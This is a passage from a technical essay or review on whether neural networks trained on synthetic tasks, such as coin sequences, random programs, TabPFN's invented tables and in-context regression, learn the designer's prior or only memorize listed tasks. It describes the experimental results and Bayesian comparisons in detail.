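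The other half of their case is that networks already prefer simple functions. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged each row as a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on these images. Such networks are built for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, unlike in these images. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

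Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences produced by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Untrained copies of its smaller predecessor GPT-2, with random weights, also produced repetitive sequences much more often than complex ones. This suggests that the preference for simple sequences doesn't come entirely from training text, although training made it stronger.

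On this account, a network could do well on the tilted four-input tasks partly because constant functions are simple and networks favour simple functions anyway. The evidence is less useful for the question of designers, though, because people collected and labelled all these datasets expecting to find a pattern in them. The compressibility of the labels may therefore reflect which problems people choose to record, as well as the world itself.

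Knowing that a designer favoured simple tasks is also not enough to work out which program she wrote. The two-coin and any-coin programs are both a few lines long, but they lead to quite different forecasts. Nearly every designer's tasks would share a bias towards simplicity, so the informative features of a task distribution are those that remain after allowing for that bias.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect this remainder to matter a great deal. They find it highly implausible that users of learning algorithms rely on any general assumption that the world is easy to learn, and think each application rests instead on local assumptions about its own subject. The two positions are compatible if a shared preference for simplicity raises a network's accuracy above chance and local assumptions account for much of the further improvement. The size of each contribution would have to be measured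 case by case.

What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. As a list of labels, 0110 looks less regular than 0000. But if the four inputs are the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, then 0110 marks the pairs whose two digits differ, which most programming languages can express with a single operation. A bias towards 0110 would therefore look arbitrary if the labels were described as a list, but would look like an ordinary preference for simplicity in a language with that operation.

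### Tasks from random programs

If simplicity is all that a task set needs, a designer could have a computer generate the tasks at random. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues came close to doing this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated programs from random instructions, ran them, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol under log loss. The procedure is the same as in the coin example, with a random program in place of a random coin.

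They wanted to approximate *Solomonoff induction*, a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers every program that a universal computer can run. Each additional bit of length halves a program's prior probability. If the data come from a program whose shortest version is N bits long, this predictor makes fewer than N errors in total. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff induction exactly.

Larger networks predicted the outputs of random programs better than smaller ones did. Transformers trained only on such outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The programs were not written with those tasks in mind, so a task set can be somewhat useful for purposes that nobody built into it.

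However, Grau-Moya and colleagues still had to settle a number of details, and each affects which patterns the networks see.

| Choice | Setting | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A tiny language with seven instructions | Patterns that take few of these instructions are common |
| Program length | Every instruction equally likely at each step | Each further instruction makes a given program seven times rarer |
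| Symbols | 17, to match the algorithmic tasks | Counting returns to 0 after 16 |
| Running time | 1,000 steps | Slow computations break off early |
| Memory | 200 cells | Patterns that need more storage do not occur |
| Output | At most 256 symbols | Longer cycles never become visible |

For example, a program needs only seven instructions to keep adding one to a memory cell and printing the result. The chance of drawing exactly these seven is about one in 820,000. The program prints the numbers from 1 to 16, goes back to 0, and repeats until the time limit stops it after about 166 symbols. Training a network on such strings would favor predicting 0 after 15 and 16. The network would then learn the designers' choice of the number 17, but not their reason for it, which was to make the outputs comparable with another set of tasks.

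On strings as short as these, two universal machines can favour very different patterns. The choice of machine matters little in the long run, because a universal machine can imitate any other if its program begins with a translator. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator to the predictor's total loss. But a string of 256 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 17, carries at most 1,046 bits. Each instruction takes 2.8 bits, so a translator of 373 instructions would exceed that, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

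The designers' tastes also influenced how programs were sampled. Only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything that Grau-Moya and colleagues considered interesting. They fitted a new sampling rule to those programs, which raised the share to 2.5%, though they had not yet retrained the networks on the new programs. They also proved that a rule of this kind keeps the predictor universal as long as every program remains possible, because changing the odds of programs amounts to switching to another universal machine. This proof concerns what the predictor can eventually learn, but the new odds are not neutral, since they reflect a human judgement about which patterns are worth seeing.

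Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the training data of language models come from people and therefore suit the tasks people want done, whereas a universal machine may give such tasks very little probability. They plan to adjust the sampling so that the outputs are closer to human tasks. If they succeed, the task set will become more useful partly because it contains more information about people.

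A learner could also infer the machine itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal learner for Grau-Moya and colleagues' data as one that starts with probabilities for many possible machines, each with its own distribution over outputs, and updates those probabilities as it sees strings. In the coin example, this learner wouldn't know which program was running and would work it out from many strings. Like Solomonoff induction, this ideal is incomputable, so it describes what a learner could infer from the data about the designers' choice of machine but doesn't show that any trained network has inferred it.

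## Experiments in which the designer's prior is known

When researchers write the generating process themselves, they can compute the Bayesian predictor's forecasts and compare a trained network's forecasts with them. Feder and Urbanke did this with small transformers and six kinds of random source, from coins to chains of 64 symbols. They compared the transformers with the informed Bayesian predictor, which knows the program but not the parameters of the string it is reading. They scored both by *regret*, the expected log loss beyond that of a predictor that also knows those parameters.

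### From coins to hidden pairs

Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on the two-coin program and another on the any-coin program, then tested both on the same new strings, from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 forecasts, the two-coin transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between two Bayesian predictors with the matching priors was 2.290 bits (the standard error is 0.015 bits for each figure). The priors explain the size of the difference, because identifying which of two coins produced such a string adds about one bit to a Bayesian predictor's loss, while locating the bias somewhere between 0 and 1 adds about 3.3 bits.

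Coins are simple for a network to predict, but another of the sources has a structure that isn't visible in its symbols. It uses 16 different symbols, each standing for a pair of values, the first with two possibilities and the second with eight. Each value changes at random from one step to the next, with probabilities that depend only on its own current value. For every string, the code draws new probabilities and a new key that determines which symbol stands for which pair. A predictor that works out the key has 58 free probabilities to estimate, while one that treats the symbols as unrelated has 240. The informed Bayesian predictor averages over all 259,459,200 keys that lead to different forecasts.

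Feder and Urbanke trained two networks of each size, with different random seeds, on 25.6 million strings:

| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 symbols, in bits |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that treats the symbols as unrelated | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| Four-layer transformers | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |

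The two-layer networks did about as well as a predictor that does not model pairs. After their first 6.4 million training strings, the rest of training lowered their regret by only about 0.014 bits. The deeper networks were also wider, and the eight-layer ones had a different training schedule, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Still, the same program generated the data for every network, and only some learned its central feature. Even the two four-layer networks, which differ only in their seed, had very different results. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar limit for regression tasks with a known prior. A transformer came close to the Bayesian predictor, but less easily as the researchers added dimensions and components to the prior.

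### Tests outside the training conditions

A close match with the Bayesian predictor on common strings shows that training went well, but many different rules could produce that match. Training constrains the network's forecasts much less on strings that the source rarely generates, so a prediction made in advance about those forecasts can easily fail. If the prediction holds, it is more likely that the network has learned how the source is built, rather than only how to fit its common strings.

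Feder and Urbanke ran two tests of this kind on a source with 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of eight-valued parts. The key matching symbols to pairs was the same for every string during training. In one test, they scrambled the key at the start of each string, which left the strings as predictable as before only to someone with the new key. The informed Bayesian predictor keeps using the old key, which makes the two parts appear to influence each other, and its prior rules out such influence. For one setting of the source, they calculated that the Bayesian predictor's regret should approach 2.237 bits per symbol as the string lengthens. After 1,024 symbols, regret was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 bits for the transformer. A uniform guess among the 64 symbols would have had a regret of about 2.89 bits, so neither had gained much from reading a thousand symbols. A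 network that had only learned to count which symbol follows which would have kept improving.

In the other test, one or both parts of the pair switched to new probabilities after 256 symbols, without any signal. Since the parts are independent, two changes should raise the Bayesian predictor's regret by exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 symbols, one change had raised the transformer's regret by 0.1725 bits. Twice that is 0.345 bits, and the measured increase for two changes was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling. This result is therefore evidence that the network kept the parts separate, but not that it followed Bayes' rule. Total regret after two changes is a stricter comparison. It was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

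A further test used ordinary strings but scored only the predictions made just after a symbol's first appearance, when the string held no record of what tends to follow it. In one source, some symbols are common whatever symbol came before, and the transformer's predictions beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits, compared with 0.799 for the Bayesian predictor. In another source, no symbols are common in this way, and a transformer trained on it stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform guess. Each network thus used what had followed other symbols to predict what would follow a new one only where the designers' program made that useful.

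The agreement was less exact for coins outside the prior. The table gives the regret on the next toss after 256 tosses, in bits:

| Training program | Test tosses | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-coin | Bias 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.130 |
| Any-coin | Bias 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Two-coin | Bias 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| Any-coin | Bias 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.276 |

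The transformer with any-coin training stayed close to its Bayesian counterpart, even when the bias changed midway, but the one with two-coin training did not. On the coin with a bias of 0.4, the two-coin transformer had lower regret than the Bayesian predictor, which becomes nearly certain that the coin is the 0.2 one. On the strings that switch, the difference was largest after 228 tosses, when the transformer lost 0.174 bits less than the Bayesian predictor. At that point the 0.8 coin is in use, but a typical string still favours the 0.2 coin by about ten billion to one. This network neither followed Bayes' rule exactly nor produced nonsense when a coin was missing from the prior, which is the case Huszár asked about. Only one network was trained on each program, so another might depart from Bayes' rule differently.

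The same figures show how much the designer's choice of prior matters. Over 256 tosses of the coins it was made for, two-coin training used 2.29 fewer bits than any-coin training. With a coin of bias 0.4, it uses about 0.127 more bits per toss once the string is long, so 18 further tosses cancel the saving.

All these networks are small. The largest has 26 million parameters, a tiny number beside current language models.

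### Networks trained on invented tables

The same procedure can produce useful predictors for real data. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prior-data fitted network*. A designer writes a program that generates datasets. In each round of training, the program generates a new dataset and hides some of its labels, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining examples. Given a real dataset and an unlabelled case, the trained network returns a prediction for that case in a single pass. The designer only needs a way to draw samples from the prior by computer and never has to calculate a posterior.

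Müller and colleagues first tested the method on *Gaussian processes*, distributions over curves for which a formula gives the exact Bayesian forecast. The network's averages and error margins were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more invented datasets. They then let the smoothness and scale of the curves vary too, so there was no longer a formula for the exact forecast. The network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either.

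The best-known network of this type is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a program first randomly chooses general properties, such as the number of rows and columns. It then generates a random causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, and gives each arrow a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. To produce a row, the program feeds random noise into the graph and computes the value at every node, adding a little more noise at each arrow. Some randomly chosen nodes become the visible columns, and another becomes the column to predict. Finally, the program distorts the values and deletes some of them.

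The deletions show how a designer's purpose becomes part of a task distribution. Hollmann and colleagues wanted a network that copes with missing values. They removed values from the synthetic tables so that the network would learn a procedure for this during training, rather than writing one themselves.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. On classification tasks with default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939. The next best method, CatBoost, which combines predictions from many decision trees fitted to each dataset, averaged 0.752. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822, though CatBoost still won on some datasets. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*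 (2026) applies two later releases, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, to the properties of energetic materials, although the network was trained on tables from random causal graphs, not on chemical measurements.

None of these 100 million tables came from the real world. TabPFN's success on real ones therefore depends on its designers' judgement about how tables tend to arise, along with whatever biases the architecture and training method contribute. In this sense the network reflects some of the designers' beliefs. Their judgement also limits the network, which works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a recent successor. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) links the network's uncertainty estimates to the same resemblance, since training fits its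 whole range of forecasts to the invented data.

Much of the later work therefore tries to improve the programs that invent tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, concludes that no single program is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and cites this as the motive for the more diverse priors of TabICLv2, TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3. *TabICLv2* (2026) mentions evidence that invented tables still lack something, since further training on real tables can improve the second version of TabPFN. TabDPT, a rival network that is also competitive, trains on real datasets from the start, so its task distribution depends on what people chose to record rather than on a program.

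It is hard to tell how much any change to these priors helps. *Shaping the Prior* (2026), which studies the programs themselves, points out that the second version of TabPFN combined a richer prior with a new architecture, so its gains can't be credited to the prior alone. The advantage over older methods also depends on the field, and *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports similar performance on medical data. The coin experiments are less useful in practice but measure the prior's effect more cleanly, because only the prior changes and the network stays the same.

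### Inferring which prior is in force

A trained TabPFN has a fixed prior, which its user can change only by training the network further. A network could learn to infer the prior from its input if the prior varied during training. Feder and Urbanke tested a simple version of this, in which each training string came from one of three programs but was not labelled with its program. After four symbols, four-layer transformers came within about 0.005 bits of a Bayesian predictor that weighs the three programs by their posterior probabilities. Feder and Urbanke also proved that even an endless string may not be enough to identify its program. Two of the three programs can produce any set of transition probabilities in which none is zero, so for most of their strings some doubt remains about which program was used.

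In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) give the network more information by putting several tasks from the same prior in one input. In the coin example, the input would contain strings from 20 coins that one program chose, followed by the first few tosses of a twenty-first. Their actual tasks are regression problems with eight unknown coefficients. For each input, the code draws a number between −8 and 8 as the centre of the prior, then draws the coefficients of 21 tasks around that centre. The network receives 50 examples from each of the first 20 tasks and then forecasts outcomes in the last one.

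Zhu and colleagues compared the network with two Bayesian calculations, one given the centre and one that infers it from the same 20 datasets. The network's forecasts were close to those of the second. A network given only the last task did worse, as expected if its weights contain an average over all the centres. In a variant with yes-or-no outcomes, the difference was clear after five examples from the last task and had nearly disappeared after 20.

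These results leave open whether the network treats the 20 datasets as evidence about the prior or pools all the examples as if they belonged to one large task. Zhu and colleagues tested this by keeping the last task fixed and replacing the other datasets with ones from different priors. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior than to those of one that pools the examples. The researchers also supplied different samples of datasets from the same prior, which should affect the forecasts less as the number of datasets grows. The average divergence between the resulting forecasts fell from 0.0074 with one dataset to 0.0009 with 30, in separately trained networks.

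*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check with two, five or ten possible priors, few enough for an exact calculation. It uses only cases in which the exact method makes sizeable errors, because two good predictors will always look alike on easy cases. The transformer stayed close to the exact method on these harder cases.

Zhu and colleagues trained a network on inputs with up to ten example datasets. With ten, its average divergence from the correct forecast was 0.0014. With 15 or 20, the divergence rose to about 0.03, although more evidence about the prior ought to help, while that of the Bayesian calculation stayed at 0.0022. They attribute most of this failure to the inputs being longer than any in training.

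The range of priors in training matters too. Networks trained only on priors where extreme coefficients are rare still did well when extremes were moderately common, but failed when they were so common that the prior had no defined mean. A Bayesian calculation restricted to the same range of priors failed in nearly the same cases. Training on a wider range of priors removed most of the problem. But when the centre of the prior lay outside the training range, the network did better than the Bayesian calculation if it had few examples from the last task. The calculation rules out such centres, while Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates.

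Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on weather records, where the network had to predict air temperatures and the example datasets came from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, two example datasets lowered the test loss from −2.02 to −2.33. (The loss can be negative because the network forecasts a probability density.) They then trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second. The example datasets still helped on held-out days from the end of the training period, but in the later months they raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. A network that uses examples to infer which prior applies can therefore do far worse than one without them if the relation between the examples and the task has changed.

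### Programs without purposes

Of all these networks, Zhu and colleagues' comes closest to inferring something about a designer. It can identify the prior that produced a set of 20 datasets, if the prior belongs to a family like those in its training. But the prior was drawn at random, so there was no reason behind the choice for the network to discover.

People wrote the programs for a purpose. Hollmann and colleagues, for example, wanted to make predictions about real tables. That aim was the same for all 100 million invented tables, so training did not reward the network for distinguishing it from other aims that would have led to the same program.

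An experimenter could vary the purposes by asking people with different aims to choose the priors. The ideal forecast would then depend on how likely a person with a given aim is to choose each prior. Nobody knows this exactly, so the network's forecasts could no longer be compared with an exact ideal. Simulating the designer would keep that comparison possible. The code could draw a goal at random and choose the coins that serve it best, and a network might well learn to infer the goal from the coins. But a lookup table that assigns the same coins to each setting of a switch would produce identical data, so the network's success would be equally good evidence that it had inferred the switch's setting.

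## Learning the list of training tasks or the rule that produced them

A rule for generating tasks may allow infinitely many, but designers often draw only a limited number from it. If the any-coin program draws a hundred biases once and reuses them, the predictor with the lowest training loss is the Bayesian one whose prior covers only those hundred coins. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *memorizing predictor*. The paper also describes a *generalizing predictor*, whose prior is the wider distribution from which the designer drew the list, here all biases between 0 and 1. The generalizing predictor does worse on the listed coins, yet under some conditions trained networks end up much closer to it than to the memorizing predictor.

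### Two predictors for linear regression

In the best-studied case, each task is a vector of coefficients, w. An example consists of a vector of inputs, x, and an output, y, which equals w·x plus random noise with variance σ². After reading a few examples, the network must predict the output for new inputs, and the designer scores it by squared error. Both ideal predictors estimate w and multiply the estimate by the new inputs. The memorizing predictor averages the listed tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples:

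estimate of w = Σ over listed tasks (weight of task × w of task)

weight of task ∝ exp(−(sum of the task's squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

The generalizing predictor uses no list:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is the input of one example, y holds the corresponding outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits the coefficients to the examples while pulling them towards zero. It gives the Bayesian prediction if the designer draws each coefficient independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

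In a simple example, each task is a single coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the list contains only tasks 1 and 2. Both predictors receive examples from an unlisted task with coefficient 1.4, all with input 1 and with outputs that average 1.4. After one example, the memorizing predictor estimates 1.40 and ridge regression estimates 1.12. After sixteen, the memorizing predictor estimates 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 1.38. The memorizing predictor now assigns nearly all its probability to task 1, which is wrong but is the closest task on the list.

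### More tasks, and a paradox

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained transformers with both predictors. Their tasks had eight coefficients, each input contained up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. For each list length, they drew that many tasks from the normal distribution and trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million inputs, each combining a task from the list with fresh examples.

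With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error matched the memorizing predictor's, close to the minimum on listed tasks and high on new ones. With longer lists, the transformer did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks. As the lists grew further, it came close to ridge regression, although it had still trained only on listed tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of training inputs without adding tasks. For shorter lists of tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect from more training on the same list. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it instead brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks.

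This is paradoxical because training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss on listed tasks, where the memorizing predictor is still better than ridge regression. The transformer solves new tasks well because it fails to minimize its training loss. A perfect optimizer, given a large enough network, would have produced the memorizing predictor, which does worse on tasks outside the list. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues agree about the behaviour but argue that it is Bayesian with a different prior, the designer's distribution.

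Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network just needed more time to learn a long list. They used a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold. With shorter lists, this transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The number of steps before it turned grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, up to 2¹⁰ tasks. At that rate, a list four times as long should have taken about twice as many steps. For longer lists, however, the transformer was still approaching ridge regression after two million steps.

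Alternatively, the network might store the whole list imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues imitated this by replacing each listed task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a narrow spread of similar tasks. They chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the tasks. It rose only to about 2¹⁵ for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but made the transformer's forecasts less accurate. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold. Two networks trained on the same list of tasks could therefore differ in whether they memorize the list. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment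 Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a threshold also exists when the training tasks have a more structured distribution, and that it does not depend on which tasks are used for testing.

### Loss against complexity

To predict which of the two predictors a network would resemble, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers in three settings. The first was linear regression. In the second, each task is an urn with several kinds of ball, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. With two kinds of ball, this is the any-coin program with a finite list of coins, and the generalizing predictor is Laplace's formula. The third is classification, where the network must label a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in its input. It can find the label in the input or recall it from training.

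Their account treats training as a contest between the two predictors. After N training steps, the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the listed tasks. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code for each predictor together with any tasks it has to store. They fit α, β and γ to the data. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

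Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizing predictor unless the list is very short. As training continues, the memorizing predictor's advantage on listed tasks adds up and can outweigh its complexity. A longer list delays this because it takes more space to store and resembles the full distribution more closely, which shrinks L_G − L_M. The formula therefore explains both the effect of more tasks and the *loss of generalization*, in which a network that could solve new tasks gradually stops doing so with longer training.

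The formula fit well when Wurgaft and colleagues tested it in 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' forecasts. It also predicted that the time until a network stops generalizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The researchers confirmed this for urns, though the longest runs departed from the prediction. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller.

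Some of this success comes from fitting. The exponent β determines how much complexity counts, and its value comes only from the network's behaviour. In three of the classification conditions, the compressed code did not reflect a difference in complexity, so the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's size by five. The fits also cover only inputs from listed tasks, but it is the forecasts for new tasks that distinguish a rule from a list.

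Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that long training on a long list only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster to the memorizing one. They infer that these networks would eventually stop generalizing too, although the runs were too short to show it. In their view, the original claim considered only the distance to ridge regression. However, the lists beyond the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment were more than thirty times as long. The measurements don't contradict each other, so the disagreement is about what would happen with much longer training. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, a network could keep generalizing indefinitely if the list is so long that the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts.

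*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing for the urns without fitted parameters. Learning a list of 512 urns with 32 kinds of ball requires estimating about 16,000 probabilities. An ideal learner's excess loss is about half that number divided by the number of balls seen in training, so it needs many more than 16,000 balls to learn the list accurately. The amount of data needed to learn the generalizing predictor doesn't depend on the number of urns, so with enough urns that predictor is learned first. One-layer transformers closely followed both data scales.

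Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network inevitably loses its ability to generalize as the training data grow, unless something limits its parameters or its training. They also consider the word "memorizing" misleading, because the predictor stores the urns, not the strings drawn from them. It still has to infer which urn each new string came from. In the equations of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), by contrast, the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are ten training tasks but falls steadily when there are a hundred.

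### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how networks carry out the two strategies. Their tasks were *Markov chains*, random processes in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. With ten symbols, a chain is a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew a list of these tables at random and trained two-layer transformers on strings generated from them.

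A network can count how often each symbol occurs in a string, or how often each symbol follows each other one. It can use either kind of count to forecast directly, or to recognize which listed chain produced the string. That makes four strategies, and Gibson and colleagues found a phase of training for each. Every network began by forecasting from symbol counts. What came next depended on the number of chains:

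| Chains in the list | After the symbol counts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network recognizes listed chains, from symbol counts and later from pair counts |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forecasts from pair counts, which works for any chain, and later switches to recognizing listed chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It forecasts from pair counts and continues to do so |

The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the time before networks switched to using the list. That time grew faster and faster as the list became longer, and the curve goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorize, is about 5,000.

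Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each phase by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how much the forecasts changed. The transformers used an *induction head* to forecast from pair counts. Its first layer adds a record of the previous symbol to each symbol. Its second layer finds the earlier places where the current symbol occurred and averages what came next, so the circuit contains no table of any particular chain.

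To recognize a listed chain from pair counts, the network converts each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages these vectors over the string. The last part of the network turns this average, which Gibson and colleagues call a *task vector*, into a forecast for the current symbol. When they inserted the task vector from one chain's string while the network was processing another chain's string, the network used the first chain's probabilities to forecast. The task vector therefore determines which of the stored tables the network uses.

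The threshold of 94 chains depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to the circuit that memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the induction head's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. It rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Of 64 transformers trained with 94 chains from different random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

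The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from its last part reduced the threshold by a factor of ten. The same model learned to forecast new chains without an induction head when its task vector was large enough and it trained on enough chains. Finding a task vector in a network is therefore not enough to conclude that the network holds a list.

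The two thresholds help reconcile the other results. Between the thresholds, generalization is temporary, as Wurgaft and colleagues expect. Above the upper one, generalization lasts because the network's capacity is limited. This is the exception that Cagnetta and Christensen allow for.

### The rule or a simple solution

A network that predicts like the memorizing predictor models the particular tasks the designer drew. If its predictions instead match the generalizing predictor's, they fit the rule she used to draw the tasks, and the network seems to have inferred that rule from a sample. But it may have learned a simple method that works for many rules, including hers.

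The experiments give good reason to suspect this. Ridge regression, counting transitions and adding one to each count are textbook methods that a statistician would try without knowing anything about the designer. The researchers chose uniform and normal distributions, for which such methods are optimal or nearly so. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the generalizing predictor is favored because it is simple, and its agreement with the designer's distribution is not a separate factor.

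Some networks also learn to solve tasks that the rule could not have produced. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for tasks confined to low-dimensional subspaces, that diverse training can enable a network to solve tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution. Experiments with transformers such as GPT-2 agreed. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes simulations in which networks were trained on regression tasks covering a limited range of angles. Once that range exceeded roughly 120°, or 135° with noisier outputs, the networks could also solve tasks from a broader space. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is the designer's rule could never infer a task that the rule excludes, so these networks had learned something broader than the rule.

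Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. They conclude that beyond it, transformers learn the optimal predictor for whichever distribution produced the tasks. However, their stand-in for the optimal predictor was another transformer, trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. If transformers tend towards something like ridge regression, both models would have tended towards it. Among methods that are linear in the outputs, ridge regression is the best for any independent coefficients with mean 0 and the same known variance, so it may do nearly as well as the optimal predictor on Laplace tasks.

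Even ridge regression uses some information about the rule. The constant in its formula is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients, which equals σ² here because the coefficients have a variance of 1. If the designer had drawn coefficients with a variance of 4, the best constant would be 0.0625 instead of 0.25. A transformer that matches ridge regression with the right constant has learned how widely the coefficients vary, though perhaps nothing else about their distribution. Networks can learn much more intricate rules when every string comes from a new task, as Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers did with hidden pairs, but it is less clear that they do so from a finite list of tasks.

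An experiment could settle this by using a rule whose optimal predictor differs clearly from the simple method. Suppose each task has 20 coefficients, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The coefficients have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula for ridge regression stays the same. There are 1,048,576 such tasks, few enough for a computer to average over all of them exactly. The experiment would put 2¹⁷ of them on the training list, well above the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found for 16 and 32 coefficients, and test the network on the rest.

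With many examples, the memorizing predictor would choose a listed task that usually has one coefficient wrong, while the other two predictors would come close to the true task. With few examples, ridge regression and the rule's predictor would disagree. Suppose there is a single coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example has input 1 and output 0.6. Ridge regression would estimate the coefficient as 0.48, while the rule's predictor, which allows only +1 and −1 as true values, would estimate 0.98. A transformer that gave estimates like 0.98 for unlisted tasks would have learned something specific to this rule. If the transformer matched ridge regression instead, it might be too small to compute the rule's predictor, so the designer would need to check this by training an identical transformer on all 1,048,576 tasks.

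## What the internal states of trained networks record

Even if a transformer matched the rule's predictor on unlisted tasks, researchers would have to examine its activations to learn how. For example, one network predicting coin flips might keep a running count of heads and tails, while another might store the whole string and recompute each forecast from it.

Decoding the coin's bias from a network's activations proves little by itself, because this would be possible even if the activations only stored a copy of the tosses. The evidence is stronger if the same method does worse on an untrained network, and stronger still if editing the decoded bias changes the network's forecast as Bayes' rule predicts.

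### Matching two machines

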